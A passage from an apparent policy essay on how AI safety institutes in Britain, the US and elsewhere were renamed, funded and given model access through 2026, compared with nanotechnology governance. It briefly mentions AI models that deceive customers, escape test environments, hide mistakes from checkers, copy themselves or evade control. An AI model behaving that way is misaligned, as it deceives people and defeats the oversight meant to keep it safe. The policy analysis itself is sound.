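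The National Nanotechnology Initiative itself turned towards competition. In 2020 the National Academies, worried mainly about China, called for an "urgent redesign". The initiative listed the four aims of the redesign as alignment with national priorities, faster commercialisation, better research facilities and a larger trained workforce. Safety was not among them, although the reviewers counted international work on environmental, health and safety (EHS) issues as an existing strength. In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended ending or substantially revising the 2003 act because the field had matured. Agencies nevertheless finished updating their 2011 EHS strategy in 2024 (National Science and Technology Council, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*, 2024).

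The attention cycle explains why routine work continued after the alarm had passed, and competition explains why priorities later changed. But the early years fit the narrow-agenda view better than anything in the AI summits does. Governments set aside a remote catastrophe, spent more on present hazards for about a decade, and eventually wrote rules for some of them. They did so partly because companies also wanted the research. Safety data can help a company sell a face cream, whereas protecting people from biased software or unfair dismissal mostly imposes costs on the organisations that use AI.

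The main difference between AI and nanotechnology is that AI's extreme risk overlaps with its ordinary ones. Studying nanotubes in mouse lungs teaches researchers nothing about self-copying machines, so funders who chose toxicology gave up on the other question almost entirely. But studying an AI model that deceives a customer or breaks out of a test may help researchers understand how a more capable one could escape control, and a government can fund both kinds of research with the same grant.

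Expert opinion on AI is also different. Grey goo's best-known theorist had stepped back from the accident scenario by 2004, and leading chemists rejected it. Some of the most cited AI researchers and the heads of several leading companies have warned of extinction, and most have not withdrawn the warning. Assemblers also came no closer to being built, which made the grey goo scenario easy to ignore, whereas AI developers release more capable systems several times a year.

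Finally, nanomaterials are chemicals, so regulators could cover them by adding a few pages to chemical laws they already knew how to enforce. Outside the European Union and China, few governments have a comparable general law to which they could add duties for frontier models. AI safety work in most countries therefore depends more on new institutions, the kind that fared worst in nanotechnology.

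## What happened to AI safety institutes and research money

By December 2025, the British and American AI safety institutes and the international network linking them to similar bodies elsewhere had all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

Some people think dropping the word "safety" hardly matters, because staff, budgets and legal duties carry on under the new name. When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025, he said its work "won't change". Others think a new name changes what the staff work on, and that funding later shifts to match. In *UK Shifts AI Focus to Prioritise Crime and Defence*, Quinn called Kyle's decision "a foundational change" to the principles behind Britain's approach.

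It is more useful to ask what each institute now studies, how much it can spend, and whether companies let it test their models before release than to ask only whether it still exists. Peters and Hogwood found that American governments mostly replaced the organisations they had built, so a body can last for decades and end up with a different job.

### Britain's institute and its four names

In April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted it both to make AI safer and to give Britain its own ability to build and use large models. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and added "safety" to the name only in November, when they turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

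*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), assigned the institute to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share what it learned. The institute was not a regulator and could not block any company's releases.

Kyle announced the fourth name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Kyle (2025) gave the details in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", a month after DeepSeek released R1. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech,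 which Kyle left to other programmes in his department.

Kyle kept a concern that the new name does not suggest, which is that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the *International AI Safety Report* on this point and wrote that the government must not ignore it.

The institute's founding paper included biased outputs among the societal effects it would test for, but most of the early results were about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and ways around models' safeguards. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, exaggerated when he said its focus had been on security from the start, and Quinn exaggerated in writing that bias and free speech had been core parts of its mission.

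The AI Security Institute's research now looks much like an AI safety agenda. The institute lists cyber misuse first among its research areas, but also includes alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not). Its researchers also study "autonomy", including whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. Ministers have described the work in similar terms. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told the House of Lords that it covered "risks from autonomous systems", and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to MPs, still called the field "AI safety".

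The institute also grew, from about 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 now, and it has £66 million a year to spend. If anything, its grants moved towards research on loss of control. In 2024 it offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's effects. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project. The UK government presented the fund as a way to protect national security and increase public confidence in AI, and so speed up adoption. But Hogarth, quoted in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, named alignment and human oversight as two of the main open questions the fund would address. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which has about £15 million for alignment research and partners including Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic.

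In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without specifying a period. Spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. If that is right, the government responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face in about three months, which is quick for a government.

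The institute's access to models also improved. In May 2024, Research Professional News reported MPs' "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models. Two years later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

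None of this access rests on law. The institute can test a model because the company consents, and the company can withdraw its consent. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made no commitment and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. Parliament also has trouble supervising the arrangement. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

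Overall, Kyle's assurance has held up quite well. The institute dropped bias, took on crime, and kept or expanded nearly everything else.

### The American centre and its ten million dollars

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In March 2024 Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company.

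In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and to resist other governments' regulation of American technology. Three months later it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack.

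The centre's budget barely changed. The agency's 2026 funding law again set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. That amount is a ceiling, so officials could spend less. The same law gave at least $55 million to NIST's AI research as a whole, so a good deal of federal work on measuring AI happens outside the centre.

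The first sign that funding was following the new language came in the 2027 budget plans. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's overall budget by 28 per cent, excluding projects earmarked by Congress. The administration's stated reasons for the increase included global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre would test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse the best Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. The plan does not mention models that act against their developers' wishes.

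Members of Congress had similar or larger ambitions. A draft bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to the technology blog Tech Jack Solutions, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. On 25 June 2026 a House committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That bill would also let the commerce secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency and what further authority it needs (House Science Committee, 2026).

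While Congress debated these plans, the centre was getting weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. By August the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that politics would influence the findings, but others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

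In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treated the "super intelligence" label as part of an effort to improve AI's image. The new name is therefore weak evidence of what the staff do.

The American case fits the pessimists' view much better than the British one does. The centre survived and still runs some of the same tests, but officials gave it a commercial purpose and then left it without a permanent leader during the worst year yet for AI incidents. It is less clear that the name caused any of this, because a centre with $10 million a year and no law establishing it was easy to neglect whatever officials called it.

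### The network, the report and the newer institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, sixteen days after Trump's election victory. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members said their institutes would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm".

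A year later, after talks in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, saw the new name as part of a trend. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same members as at the launch, including the United States.

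Keeping the United States in the network may have been worth a clumsy name. A government that dislikes talk of safety can still cooperate on measurement, and no one can set a sensible risk threshold without it. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and published a document on good practice in evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* says that trust and adoption both depend on understanding why AI systems behave as they do. But measuring a danger is only part of reducing it, and the new name commits members to less than the old one did.

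The *International AI Safety Report* kept its name and subject, partly because of how the governments at the Bletchley summit set it up. Independent scientists write it, and governments comment on drafts but do not negotiate the text line by line. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026, which appeared anyway. The report can therefore continue without a powerful supporter, though perhaps not without British staff and funding.

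Several governments founded institutes after safety language had begun to fade. Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. South Korea opened one the same month inside a government research institute, and Japan had set one up inside an existing technology agency in February 2024. In January 2025, days before the Paris summit, India announced an institute that would work through a group of universities, and France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security. Governments had planned most of these institutes while alarm was high, so the openings lagged behind the change in language. India was not a member of the network when the network changed its name.

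The main changes are easier to compare side by side.

| Body | Mandate | Money | Staff and leadership | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Test advanced models and research their safety, including bias | £100 million at the start, from 2023 | About 30 technical staff | Voluntary; MPs worried about access to future models |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse; alignment, control and autonomy; no focus on bias | £66 million a year; £120 million more promised | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary; had Mythos and Fable before release |
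| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Test models and write safety guidance | Up to $10 million a year | First director served about a year | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI), 2026 | Cyber, chemical and biological tests; Chinese models; American competitiveness | $10–11 million a year; $28 million requested for 2027 | No permanent director since July | Voluntary |
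| International network, 2024 | Understand AI risks and reduce harm | Members fund their own work | Ten members | Through its members |
| International network, 2026 | Science of measuring and evaluating AI | Members fund their own work | Britain coordinates | Through its members |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, from 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million over five years | Works with the research body CIFAR | Mainly through cooperation |

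### How much money goes to AI safety research

Public spending is small and comes mostly from Britain. Britain's £66 million a year is about $89 million at autumn 2026 exchange rates. Adding roughly $11 million for the American centre and $7 million for the Canadian institute gives $107 million, of which Britain pays more than four-fifths. This total is a minimum because it leaves out the European Commission's AI Office, the Asian institutes, university grants, and programmes such as the £59 million that ARIA, a British research agency, set aside over several years for AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

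Private donors give far more. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
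| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

These add up to $541 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. The figures are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and because the forecast for Longview doubles what it seems to have moved in the first half of the year. Two smaller funds would add perhaps $13 million.

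The definition of "AI safety" changes the total at least as much as these errors do. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The bulletin's total includes grants for campaigning, training and policy work, none of which fund experiments. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and puts philanthropic funding for 2025 at $220 million, about two-fifths of the bulletin's figure. Any funding total for AI safety should therefore come with a list of the activities it includes.

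Giving has risen a lot under either definition. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, gave about $40 million in 2019. Donations kept rising through 2025 and 2026 while most governments were turning towards economic growth, so private money did not follow official language. The bulletin's compiler noticed that nearly all the big funders had been in the field for years and AI's rising prominence had brought in few new donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which traces 18 lines of research since 2005, likewise found that money and research attention rarely rise and fall together, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

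Private money does seem to follow the wealth of AI companies. Chuzeville built a scenario in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders sell large shareholdings, and annual funding for strict AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field could responsibly use only about $0.92 billion of that at first, because it would lack people and projects. The scenario is not a forecast, since it depends on private valuations and donors' later choices, but it shows how much of the field's future income depends on two companies.

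The technology site TNW described independent scrutiny of frontier AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Funding for the people who check AI companies may fall if investors lose faith in those companies. Even if the companies do well, many of their critics will depend on grants from their shareholders. Some funders take precautions against this conflict of interest. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving has arranged for equity from certain investments to go to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its AI policy grants affect.

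Companies may well spend more on safety than all governments and foundations combined, but their spending should be counted separately because outsiders cannot verify the amount and a company can redirect it at short notice. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, then dissolved the team ten months later. Much internal work also serves two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

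Public and philanthropic funding for AI safety might reach $1.9 billion in 2026, which is very little compared with investment in AI. For every dollar of that funding, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend about $370 on infrastructure, based on the total Kratsios gave in New Delhi. The comparison is a bit unfair, because data centres cost far more than researchers. Research on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects peaked at 7.4 per cent of the American nanotechnology budget, but both of those figures were for public research. Safety research doesn't need as much money as building AI, but it does need enough computing power to study the largest models, and that becomes more expensive as investment grows.

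### What protects an institute

A body is best protected from closure when it has legal duties. The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission cannot drop those duties without asking governments and the European Parliament to change the law. Neither the British institute nor the American centre is protected in this way. Lutnick was able to rename the centre and change its duties by announcement, much as the NIH was able to end its recombinant DNA committee without a vote in Congress.

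Law cannot be the whole explanation, because the British institute has no law behind it and has done best. Its technical usefulness is part of the reason. Companies get skilled testers at no charge, the government learns what to expect from the technology, and allied governments use the results. Useful bodies also gain supporters, such as OpenAI, which has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised a letter, signed by AI companies, calling for a larger NIST budget.

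Early funding probably mattered too. Britain's institute received £100 million while ministers were still interested in AI safety, so it could hire researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the time Kyle renamed it, closing it would have meant losing a team that few governments could assemble again. The American centre never had enough money to hire a team that would be so hard to replace.

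A security mission attracts the most new money. The British package of October 2026 contained £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biological threats, £120 million (29 per cent) for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for finding flaws in infrastructure and £60 million for cyber defence. In Washington, the administration wanted to more than double CAISI's budget while cutting the rest of NIST. Supporters of safety research have noticed this, and in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for money for interpretability and testing because such work was important to "maintaining the United States’ edge".

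With only two main cases, it is hard to tell which of these features matters most. The American centre had a security mission and support from industry and both parties, but still lost its director twice in four months. A security mission seems to help a body win funding but not to protect its independence.

### Which risks a security mandate drops

Critics can still object that an institute that survives by studying attackers will neglect harms that involve no attacker. They are right about discrimination, because both governments moved work on it out of their main AI testing bodies. The British programmes that Kyle named as alternatives do not have comparable access to unreleased models. The institute may have the best chance of finding out early if a frontier model judges job applicants unfairly, but looking for this is no longer a priority.

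The critics are also right about the American centre, at least judging by its plans for 2027, which list hostile uses and foreign models. A domestic model that escapes its test environment would fall under those plans only because the escape might look like a cyberattack. Subtler failures, such as a model that hides its mistakes from the people checking it, would be easier to miss.

In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a different worry about Britain. She pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and warned that scrutiny "under the banner of security" could be superficial and approve systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships, but the UK institute works closely with companies because its early access to their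 models depends on it. No public evidence shows that it has softened a finding, though outsiders would have difficulty telling if it had.

On loss of control, however, the objection has so far been wrong about Britain. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent Andy Burnham a warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that AI companies were "now using AI to build their next models", that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without people. They also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and had not been reliably shown to work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could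 outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A body with "security" in its name gave a head of government one of the clearest official warnings about loss of control since the Bletchley summit. It could do so because Kyle had left the subject in its remit and its researchers had kept studying it. The public saw the warning because Burnham chose to release it.
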